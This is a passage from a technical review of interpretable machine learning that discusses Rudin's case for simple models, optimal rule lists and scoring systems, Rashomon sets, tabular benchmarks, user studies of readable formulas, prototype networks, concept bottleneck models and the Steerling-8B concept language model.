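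Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds the condition that the outcomes should be noisy, meaning that two people with identical records can have different outcomes, as with loan defaults and rearrests. Labels for photographs are not noisy in this sense, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair.

In the same essay, she counts linear models as simple, and also carefully optimized decision trees and additive models that fit on a sheet of paper. An additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it can let the predicted risk of rearrest fall quickly in the early twenties and then level off, whereas a linear model has to change the risk by the same amount for every year of age.

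Rudin also argues that developers who can read a model notice mistakes in the data, correct them and train a better model. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset leaves out this gain.

### Power grids and credit scores

Rudin reached this view while working on New York City's power grid. From 2007 her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, inspection reports and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Boosting, which builds a long series of small models, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could discuss the logistic regression with the team, and their comments exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Rudin reports that the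 corrections improved the predictions significantly, and that the team's most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few features.

The project had no comparison group. Another team could have trained a black box, looked at its feature attributions and perhaps found some of the same faults. The case is good evidence that reading a model helps, but it doesn't show how much worse that approach would have been.

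Rudin's second example is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data, and an additive model she had helped build won one of the prizes. The organizers had not expected that anyone could build such a model.

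Bruce Hoadley, a researcher at FICO (then called Fair, Isaac), had reported much the same thing in 2001. As Rudin recounts, he found that every credit model with between 27 and 36 features performed equally well on test data. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. The statistician Leo Breiman, whose paper Hoadley was commenting on, replied that the company's algorithm was an exception.

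### Three rules that match COMPAS

The best-known example is a list of rules for predicting whether someone in Broward County will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

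The CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) algorithm produced this model from the county's data. The model has three rules followed by a default. Rudin reports that the model and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions, both for people who were arrested and for people who were not.

COMPAS sets a modest standard for accuracy. The error rates that ProPublica published imply that, when used as a yes-or-no prediction, it was right for about 65% of black and white defendants. COMPAS is also not a complicated machine learning model, so the comparison shows that courts in Broward County gained no accuracy from a secret formula, but it doesn't show whether a more powerful black box could do better. On that question, Rudin cites two studies that found standard and interpretable machine learning methods about equally accurate at predicting new offenses.

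The list's crudeness is also easy to see. It predicts an arrest for every 20-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a 21-year-old man with one prior offense, and it treats young men and women differently. The list is four lines long, so a defense lawyer could read it and raise these objections in court.

### Searching for the best small model

The usual step-by-step algorithms for building trees and rule lists can miss the best model. Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Her alternative is to state exactly what makes one model better than another and then search for the best:

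$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\right).$$

The first term is the share of the *n* training cases that model *f* gets wrong. The second is a penalty for size, which for a tree is the number of leaves, or end points. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

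Suppose one tree has 5 leaves and an error of 30%, and another has 12 leaves and an error of 26%. With a penalty λ of 0.01 per leaf, the first scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the second 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, so the smaller tree has the better (lower) score. If λ were 0.005, the scores would be 0.325 and 0.32, and the larger tree would have the better score. The choice of λ determines how much training accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller tree. Whether the smaller tree is also less accurate for new people depends on how much of the four-point difference comes from real patterns and how much from accidents in the training data. A developer can find out by testing both trees on held-out cases.

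CORELS solves this problem exactly for rule lists, where the size is the number of rules. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so the algorithm uses mathematical bounds to discard large groups of them together. For example, suppose the best list found so far scores 0.35. If four rules already misclassify 32% of all the people in the data, every list that begins with those rules will score at least 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.36, so the algorithm can skip them all. With several such bounds and fast data structures, CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

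A second algorithm, RiskSLIM, builds scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points. It minimizes the loss used in logistic regression plus a penalty for every feature with a nonzero score:

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_p\in\{-10,\dots,10\}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_jx_{ij}}\right)+\lambda\sum_j\mathbf 1[b_j\neq0].$$

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is feature *j* of person *i*, *b*ⱼ is its points, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. With 20 features, there are 21²⁰ combinations of points, or about 3 × 10²⁶. The loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped surface. The algorithm first replaces it with flat planes beneath it, which makes the problem much easier to solve. If the solution has whole-number points, the algorithm adds another plane there to tighten the approximation. If it has fractional points, the algorithm splits the problem in two, for instance into "at most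 1 point" and "at least 2 points". The algorithm can handle a moderate number of features within minutes.

Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression tends to give less accurate scores. Doctors have long designed scoring systems by hand. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before RiskSLIM helped him finish.

### Scoring one person

RiskSLIM produced this system for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison:

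| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Take a man released at 22 with three prior arrests, none of them for a local ordinance. He gets one point for having at least two arrests and one for his age. His total is 2, and his risk is 73.1%. The percentages follow from the total *s* by the formula

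$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-1)}},$$

so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

If he were released at 25 instead, his total would be 1 and his risk 50%. His risk drops 23 percentage points on one birthday because the model uses an age cutoff and whole-number points. A more flexible model could spread the change over several years, but he could not calculate his risk from it on paper.

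### Why accurate simple models might be common

These examples could be lucky exceptions, as Breiman thought Hoadley's was. The Rashomon set argument is an attempt to explain why they might be normal. Breiman himself had noticed that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film by Kurosawa in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. He also believed that accuracy usually requires complexity, and Rudin argues that the first observation undermines the second. Her reasoning has four steps:

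1. Data are limited and outcomes are noisy, so many different models are almost equally accurate.
2. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some that a simpler model could closely imitate.
3. A close imitation of an accurate model is also accurate.
4. An accurate simple model therefore probably exists.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. For a class of models *F*, the Rashomon set is

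$$R(F,\theta)=\{f\in F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\},$$

where *L̂* is the error on the training data, *f̂* is the best model in the class and θ is the extra error that people will tolerate. If the best model has an error of 20% and θ is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model with an error of up to 25%.

Noise supports the first step indirectly. It makes errors vary more from sample to sample, so complex models that looked good in training do worse on new cases. Developers respond by choosing from a simpler class, and a larger share of the models in that class are about equally good.

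A standard result in learning theory shows why limited data favor small classes. If a class contains |*F*| models, then with 95% probability the training error and true error of every one of them differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|+\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

| Training cases | One million possible models | 10³⁰ possible models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4 points | 19.1 points |
| 100,000 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |

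These are upper limits, and the real differences are usually much smaller. But a developer with 1,000 cases is more likely to be misled by training results when choosing from the larger class. Choosing from the simpler class reduces this risk much less when there are 100,000 cases.

### Whether a large set must contain a simple model

For the second and third steps, Semenova and colleagues prove a theorem with two main conditions. A small change to a model must have only a small effect on its error, and every accurate complex model must have a simple model within some distance δ. If we fill the Rashomon set with non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model, so there are at least as many accurate simple models as balls. The larger the set, the more balls fit inside it.

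The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which a large set does not guarantee. Suppose two binary features occur in all four combinations equally often, and the label is 1 when exactly one feature is 1, except that one label in ten is flipped at random. The best possible accuracy is 90%, and a tree with four leaves achieves it. An additive model can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so its accuracy is at most 70%.

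With ten features and a label that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, even the tree fails, because it would need 1,024 leaves to reach 90% accuracy. The Rashomon set would still be enormous, because a complex model could be wrong about any 60 of the 1,024 feature combinations and stay within five points of the best. But the set would contain no additive models or small trees.

Real tables are seldom this extreme, but the example shows that whether interpretable models lose accuracy depends on which kind of model counts as simple. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the same point about additive models, which lose accuracy when combinations of many features dominate the data.

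Semenova and colleagues also tried to measure Rashomon sets on 38 classification datasets. They sampled decision trees seven levels deep and estimated what share of all such trees had an error within five points of the best result from five standard algorithms, which ranged from logistic regression to random forests. On the datasets with the largest shares, the five algorithms had training accuracies within about five points of each other and did almost as well on test data.

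Even these "large" shares were only about 10⁻³⁷ percent, because the number of possible trees is enormous. Another of the paper's theorems assumes that the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are accurate, a random sample of 526 has about a 99% chance of containing at least one. At the measured shares, the sample would need more than 10³⁹ models for the same chance. The authors call random sampling artificial and acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. The argument therefore depends on some simple models lying close to accurate complex ones, which is plausible for many tabular datasets but unproven for any particular one.

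Similar performance by different algorithms was also a weaker sign of a large Rashomon set than Rudin had suggested in her earlier paper. On some datasets, the algorithms performed alike although the estimated set was small. The authors suggest that their measurements may be inaccurate, for example when features are strongly correlated. They still recommend running several standard algorithms first, which takes little computation. If all of them perform about equally well, it is probably worth searching for a readable model.

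The five-point tolerance also limits what the measurements can show. Five percentage points of error are 500 extra mistakes in every 10,000 decisions, so a simple model can belong to the Rashomon set and still be worse than the best black box by a margin that would matter to a hospital.

### Finding one model and choosing among many

Even if an accurate simple model exists, finding it can be difficult. The optimization problems that CORELS and RiskSLIM solve are computationally hard, and developers also need a subject expert to define useful features. Rudin accepts that many organizations have no analysts trained to build such models, but she argues that when the stakes are high, extra analysis costs less than a flawed model.

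Accurate sparse trees have become easier to compute. Rudin reported in 2025 that algorithms find them within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and can sometimes list every good sparse tree for a dataset. But in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax".

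A long list of good trees creates a different problem, because the trees may give conflicting reasons. Breiman worried about two statisticians who fit different models to the same data, find that both fit well, and draw different conclusions about how the world works. Two models that fit well can also reach different decisions about the same person. When they disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree about at most 10% of people. Two models that are each wrong 35% of the time, as COMPAS is, could disagree about as many as 70%.

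Noisy problems are the most likely to have an accurate simple model, but they are also where equally accurate models can differ most in their predictions. One rule list might rate a defendant high-risk for a stated reason that is faithful to the list, while another list of the same length and accuracy rates him low-risk. Black boxes have the same problem, but it is harder to see in them.

Rudin considers the choice among models an advantage because experts can pick the one that makes the most sense to them, or add their own requirements, without losing accuracy. She notes that some other researchers disagree. Her view is most convincing when the experts choose before anyone knows whom the choice will affect, and less convincing when a lender can pick whichever model is easiest to defend.

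Outside knowledge can narrow the choice of model. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, starts from a diagram of what causes what, which experts can draw or help to check. He then fits an additive model or a short formula to each variable, using only its direct causes as inputs. He reports predictions competitive with those of black boxes. The result depends on the diagram being correct, which nobody can fully verify from the data.

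### Benchmarks on tabular data

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found in early comparisons that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a popular collection of datasets. If predictive power means the reduction in error compared with always guessing the most common outcome, the remaining gap can still matter. For example, if guessing has an error rate of 40% and the best complex model has one of 20%, a simple model with 90% of that improvement would have an error rate of 22%.

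The most informative recent comparison is *TabArena*, a continually updated benchmark by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their quality standards. They tested 16 kinds of model, including one modern additive model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM learns a curve for each feature and can add a limited number of two-feature interactions.

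They also tested tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table in which some rows have labels, such a network can predict the missing labels without further training.

The table shows results for models that the researchers tuned and then averaged over several settings. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, summarizes how often a model beats the others. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average across datasets.

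| Model | Kind | Elo rating | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1201 | 14.9% |

By these ratings, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, and the EBM would beat a random forest on about 63%. Linear models ranked below even a random forest with default settings, which is consistent with Rudin's view that such models are often too simple.

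The EBM's disadvantage is consistent but not large. If the average percentages applied exactly to a dataset where an EBM had an AUROC of 0.80 (an error of 0.20 by the benchmark's measure), CatBoost would have an AUROC of about 0.815 and the best method about 0.83. An EBM was the best method on two of the 51 datasets. The average disadvantage is compatible with Rudin's statement that there is *often* no significant difference, but it is evidence against assuming that there is none.

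TabPFNv2's rating understates its performance. It could run on only 33 of the datasets, those with at most 10,000 training cases and 500 features, and the researchers substituted a default random forest's results on the rest. On the 33 datasets it outperformed the other models by a large margin. This challenges the idea that simple models are safest when data are scarce. The learning-theory bound assumes that a developer chooses a model using only the data at hand, but a foundation model also uses patterns learned in earlier training. Many medical datasets are small, so the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model may be growing for some of the decisions that matter most.

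Foundation models are not always more accurate, however. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compared them with boosted trees on four datasets. Their accuracy gains were typically under one percentage point, and one foundation model was 1.7 points worse on a dataset about adults' incomes. Researchers are also trying to make such models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs the curves of an additive model in one step.

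Other comparisons are more favorable to additive models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, studied a new generation of these models, and Billa and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence against a general trade-off. Billa and colleagues' own benchmark includes no black boxes, but it shows how much the choice of interpretable model matters. EBMs and short mathematical formulas were consistently the most accurate at predicting a number. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most of the decisions that Rudin discusses, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would be most accurate. A developer who finds one interpretable method inaccurate may therefore do better with another.

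TabArena is an incomplete test of Rudin's claim because it left out rule lists, scoring systems and optimized sparse trees, which are the easiest models to read. An EBM with 50 features has at least 50 curves, so even a perfect result for EBMs would not show that a model with three rules is accurate enough. The benchmark's EBM scores also come from averaging at least eight fitted models, and a single EBM might score slightly worse.

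Erickson and colleagues also tested every dataset as it was, without creating new features, which they acknowledge could change the ranking. Their comparison therefore doesn't test the second part of Rudin's claim, that reading a model leads to better data. To test it, researchers could give the same raw records to two groups of teams, one building readable models and the other using black boxes with post-hoc explanations, and compare the accuracy of their final models on new cases.

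## Whether models built to be interpretable can be understood

Rudin's alternative to explaining black boxes works only if people can understand the models she recommends. Lipton's standard is that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say what people understand about it, who understands it, and what the understanding helps them do. A readable model could help an engineer find a mistake in the data without helping a judge know when to disregard a score.

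### Readable models that still need explaining

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for people to understand a model, but not sufficient. They find that researchers use "ante-hoc" interpretability, meaning interpretability built in from the start, in two ways. Rudin uses it for models whose form follows the constraints of their field, while others use it for any model whose workings are visible. Both uses assume a reader with technical training and knowledge of the subject, so a patient may not understand a model that its engineers do.

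Such a reader can misread even a small model. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues, who showed people a drawing of a decision tree and asked which feature was most important. People tended to pick the feature at the top, which isn't always the most important. Suppose a lender's tree first checks whether an applicant is over 25, then rejects older applicants with a debt ratio above 45% and younger ones with a ratio above 40%. Age is at the top, but it changes the decision only for people with a debt ratio between 40% and 45%.

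A very large tree is also transparent, but nobody can understand all of it at once. Software can still extract the one path that applies to a particular applicant, or compare neighboring end points to find a change that would alter the result. These explanations are produced after training, but they are exact because the software reads them from the tree itself. Sokol and Vogt therefore care less about when an explanation is produced than about whether it comes from the model or from a substitute. Rudin also objects mainly to substitutes, and she accepts that a large transparent model can be explained by showing only the relevant part.

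Additive models have an advantage here because people can study one curve at a time. Sokol and Vogt note that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, although practice lets them group several items into one. Their position paper has no experiment, so it can't show how often people misunderstand readable models or whether the misunderstandings lead to worse decisions.

### What people do with a simple formula

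Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The simplest version used two features:

$$\text{price}=\$350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+\$1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-\$260{,}000.$$

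The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups used a model with two or eight features, and saw either its formula or only its output. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price. Any difference between the four groups with a model therefore had to come from how the researchers presented it.

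For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for ten ordinary apartments:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
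| Eight features, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's output, so the formula was simulatable in Lipton's sense. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features, and their own estimates were no more accurate. All four groups would have done better by copying the model's price. The group that saw the eight-feature formula had the worst results of the four in every column, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

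The researchers also tested whether people noticed a mistake by the model. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives it a price of about $1.5 million. It had no true sale price, but the researchers were confident that this was much too high. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, so they corrected the mistake less.

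This result bears on Rudin's argument that a readable score would help judges take account of facts outside the model. People who saw the two-feature formula could tell that it ignored the number of bedrooms, which was on the screen. They knew exactly what the formula left out, as a judge with a readable score would, but this did not help them adjust for it.

Three more experiments tried to find out why:

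- With 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, to resemble those in the rest of the country, the main results were the same.
- When 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, those with a visible formula corrected the mistake about as well as the others.
- In the last experiment, 800 people saw two strange apartments, some with a warning about the unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, a visible formula again made people correct the model less. With it, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

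Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd apartment. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, though the researchers did not measure attention directly. A pilot study suggests that people also absorb a simple model's reasoning. Participants who had seen the short formula gave first estimates closer to the model's price, which they had not yet seen. This would help field workers who need to apply a rule from memory, but it makes a person's judgment a less independent check on the model.

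The participants were laypeople who received a flat fee and had nothing at stake, and the experiments covered only one kind of model. Judges or doctors might behave differently. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against the assumption that seeing a model's formula helps people catch its errors.

The researchers did benefit from transparency. They invented an apartment with too many bathrooms because they had seen that the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. Such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Reading a model may therefore help a developer looking for faults more than a user deciding one case. This is consistent with Rudin's experience on the power grid, where engineers examined the model to find what was wrong with it.

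### Accurate models that disagree

Breiman's worry that equally good models can lead to different conclusions applies to anyone who reads a model to learn about the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of training additive models on ten datasets. On the Broward County arrest data, race had almost no effect on the predicted risk in one model and a strong effect in another of similar accuracy. Length of stay in custody also made no difference in one model, while in another the risk rose steeply with it.

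A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that race *r* and neighborhood *z* are each recorded as 0 or 1 and are always equal. The formulas

$$\text{risk}=0.3+0.2\,r\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{risk}=0.3+0.2\,z$$

then give everyone the same prediction. An auditor who reads the first formula sees a racial difference of 20 percentage points. An auditor who reads the second sees a model that doesn't use race, although it treats the two racial groups in exactly the same way as the first.

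In real data the features overlap only partly, and the training procedure determines how to divide the effect among them. The EBM, the additive model in the TabArena benchmark, is trained on each feature in turn. Chang and colleagues built a variant that always trains on whichever feature reduces the error most, so it tends to ignore weaker features whose information other features also contain. On the arrest data, the variant's loss (a measure of error that also penalizes misplaced confidence) was only 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's. But the standard EBM showed much larger effects of race and sex than the variant, which showed little or none.

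Chang and colleagues conclude that models using few features can hide bias, and they recommend the standard EBM for finding it. Their advice conflicts with Rudin's preference for sparse models, at least when the purpose is to audit the data. A model with fewer features is still easier to read for a defense lawyer who wants to check how a score was calculated.

They also warn that sparse models may do worse on small groups. The variant's loss was 6.5% higher than the standard EBM's for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them, and the variant did slightly better on 11 Native American defendants. A larger census dataset gives somewhat stronger evidence. The variant's loss on it was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other".

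The choice of training method also affects whether a reader can find faulty data. In records from intensive care units, clinicians often had not measured how well healthier patients took up oxygen, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The EBM's curve drops sharply at exactly 332, which would make a careful reader suspicious. A model built from smooth curves could not represent the drop, so it spread the fault over a wide range of values and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. Rudin's argument that readable models expose mistakes in data therefore depends on choosing a model whose form can show them.

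### Prototype networks for images

Rule lists and additive models need meaningful features, which photographs don't have. One alternative is a prototype network, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped develop. A user can see that the network classified a bird as a particular species because the bird's head resembled one in the training images.

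Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe how it works:

1. An ordinary image network divides the picture into a grid and turns each position into a list of numbers.
2. During training, ProtoPNet learns several prototypes for each class, which are lists of numbers of the same length. At the end it replaces each prototype with the closest list from a real training image of that class, so that there is a picture to show the user.
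3. For a new image, the network measures the distance *d* between every grid position and every prototype, and converts it to a similarity score:
$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}.$$
4. It keeps the highest score for each prototype, then uses a weighted sum of these scores to choose the class.

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

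The displayed similarities are faithful in one respect, because the network adds them up to reach its answer. However, the network measures similarity by comparing unreadable lists of numbers that a deep network has produced. The explanation makes sense to a user only if image parts with similar numbers also look similar to people.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on photographs of 200 bird species. They then altered parts of a photograph by at most 3% of the brightness range, too little for people to notice. Before the change, the network correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. Afterward, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. It still named the right species, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the problem.

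For the second experiment, they compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint marks. They then gave the networks compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph. The two looked nearly identical to people, but the similarity scores fell sharply for the uncompressed version, and accuracy fell too. The networks had been using the compression marks to identify the species, but the explanation only highlighted parts of the bird.

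The first experiment required a deliberate attack, but the failure in the second could happen by accident if one hospital compresses its scans and another doesn't. The second experiment is also a counterexample to Rudin's suggestion that an interpretable model would have exposed the word "portable" in chest x-rays. A prototype could show a printed word, but compression marks, like the blur in the tests of saliency maps, aren't in any one place that it could highlight.

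The paper presents these results mainly through example images, so it doesn't establish how often such failures occur. It still describes prototypes as useful and suggests two repairs: training on deliberately altered images and on more varied versions of each image. Both made the networks more robust but less accurate.

### Concept bottleneck models and their leaks

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. One part of the model predicts named concepts, such as "fever" or "low blood pressure", from the input, and a second part predicts the label from those concepts alone. If the second part is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the predicted concept values. Someone who sees a wrong concept can correct it and get a new prediction.

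The training data must record the true concepts as well as the label, and training uses one loss for mistakes about concepts and another for mistakes about the label. When developers train the concept and label predictors together, a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to this problem, known as concept leakage, in 2021.

For example, suppose a model reads patient records and has one concept, fever. Half of the patients have a fever, and half of those have sepsis. Nobody else has it. The rest of the record shows which patients have sepsis, but the second part of the model receives only the fever score. Training could lead to these scores:

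| Patients | Share of all patients | Fever score |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and sepsis | 25% | 1.0 |
| Fever without sepsis | 25% | 0.9 |
| No fever | 50% | 0 |

The fever concept will look perfect to anyone who checks it, because every patient with a fever scores above 0.5 and nobody else does. A model given only who has a fever could be right about sepsis at most 75% of the time, but this one can be right every time by predicting sepsis when the score is above 0.95. If a doctor sees a score of 0.9 for a patient who certainly has a fever and corrects it to 1, the prediction changes to sepsis.

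Training favors this code because it costs so little. With the usual logarithmic loss, giving a quarter of the patients 0.9 instead of 1 adds

$$0.25\times(-\ln 0.9)\approx0.026$$

to the average concept loss. Without the code, the label loss can't fall below 0.5 × ln 2 ≈ 0.347, and with it the label loss can approach zero. The developer would have to weight the concept loss about 13 times as heavily to make this code unprofitable, and the model could then use 0.99 instead of 0.9. The single-pixel explanations that identified handwritten digits arose in much the same way, from training two networks together.

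Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove this leak. A more general remedy, from Koh and colleagues, was to train the two parts separately, so that the second part learns only from the true concepts and can't learn a code. But in the sepsis example, either remedy lowers the accuracy back to 75%, because fever alone doesn't contain enough information. Leaking raises accuracy most when the list of concepts is incomplete.

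Ismail and colleagues proposed a different design in 2024, which adds a channel for information that no named concept covers and penalizes overlap between that channel and the named concepts. The model no longer has to encode the leftover information under a misleading name, but part of each prediction then depends on unnamed quantities.

### A language model built from concepts

The largest test of this design so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. The team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the randomization tests of saliency maps. Their results, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, are evidence against the view that language models have to be black boxes.

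The team first needed a list of concepts for general text, and none existed. They had a language model write about 500 million short tags for passages from a sample of the training data. They then grouped the tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left about 33,700 named concepts. A smaller model then labeled the whole training collection of 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

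Steerling has a conventional network that turns the text into a list of numbers. Before the model chooses a token, a concept module rewrites that list as a sum of three parts:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon.$$

Here *k̂* is the contribution of the named concepts, *û* is the contribution of a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The last step is linear, so the score of every possible token splits exactly into the same three parts. A user can see, for instance, how much each named concept raised the score of the token the model chose.

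#### What the design costs

To measure how the concept module affects performance, the team trained smaller models with and without it, the largest using up to about a thousand times as much computation as the smallest. The module slightly changed the rate at which the models improved with more computation, and the performance penalty did not appear to grow. In Steerling itself, the module accounts for about 4% of the parameters. On standard benchmarks, the model scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. Labeling the training data is also an expense that an ordinary model doesn't have.

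#### What remains opaque

About 88% of the total size of the contributions to Steerling's token scores passes through the concept module, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 1 point to a score, the unnamed ones 8 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 90%, even though named concepts would account for only 10% of the score.

The network that calculates the concept scores is also unreadable. A user can learn that the concept "contract law" made a certain word more likely, but not why the network gave contract law a high score. The team accepts this and describes its notion of interpretability as a guarantee for specified questions, not an account of every part of the model, which is the kind of limited claim Lipton asked for.

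Concept leakage also remains possible. The team gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the output would be calculated correctly, but its name would describe only part of the information it carries. To discourage leakage, the team often replaced the model's concept scores with the true labels early in training, and less often later. They also penalized overlap between the named and unnamed parts. That penalty detects only linear relationships between them, so it could miss gender information present only in the "sports" score.

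A concept's name may not describe all of its effects on a model's output. In one experiment, the team subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", and words about publishing became less likely, as intended. But unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been making them less likely. A user who knew only the concept's name could not have predicted these increases, which the team now blocks.

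Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation, both closer to post-hoc methods. One scores the words of the prompt using Integrated Gradients, starting from a blank token. The model saw many blanks in training, which removes a common objection to such scores, but the calculation still passes through mixtures of a blank and a word, which no training text contains. The other finds similar passages in the training data by searching an index made by a different model, with a small network to translate between the two. The team says the results show similarity, not influence.

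#### Whether people recognize the concepts

To test its concept names, the team showed nine participants lists of words typical of 100 concepts and asked them to name what each list had in common. The participants rated 55% of the lists as recognizable, 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, participants then rated how well several names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from related concepts.

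The words in this study came from labeled text, so the results are better evidence for the list of concepts than for Steerling's use of it. In a test of Steerling itself, a language model rated how well the words that each concept promotes match the concept's name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Neither test required anyone to predict Steerling's output or catch its mistakes. The apartment experiments are a reason to test those abilities separately, because participants could read every number in the formula and still overlooked an obvious error.

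## Explanations in clinical decisions and in law

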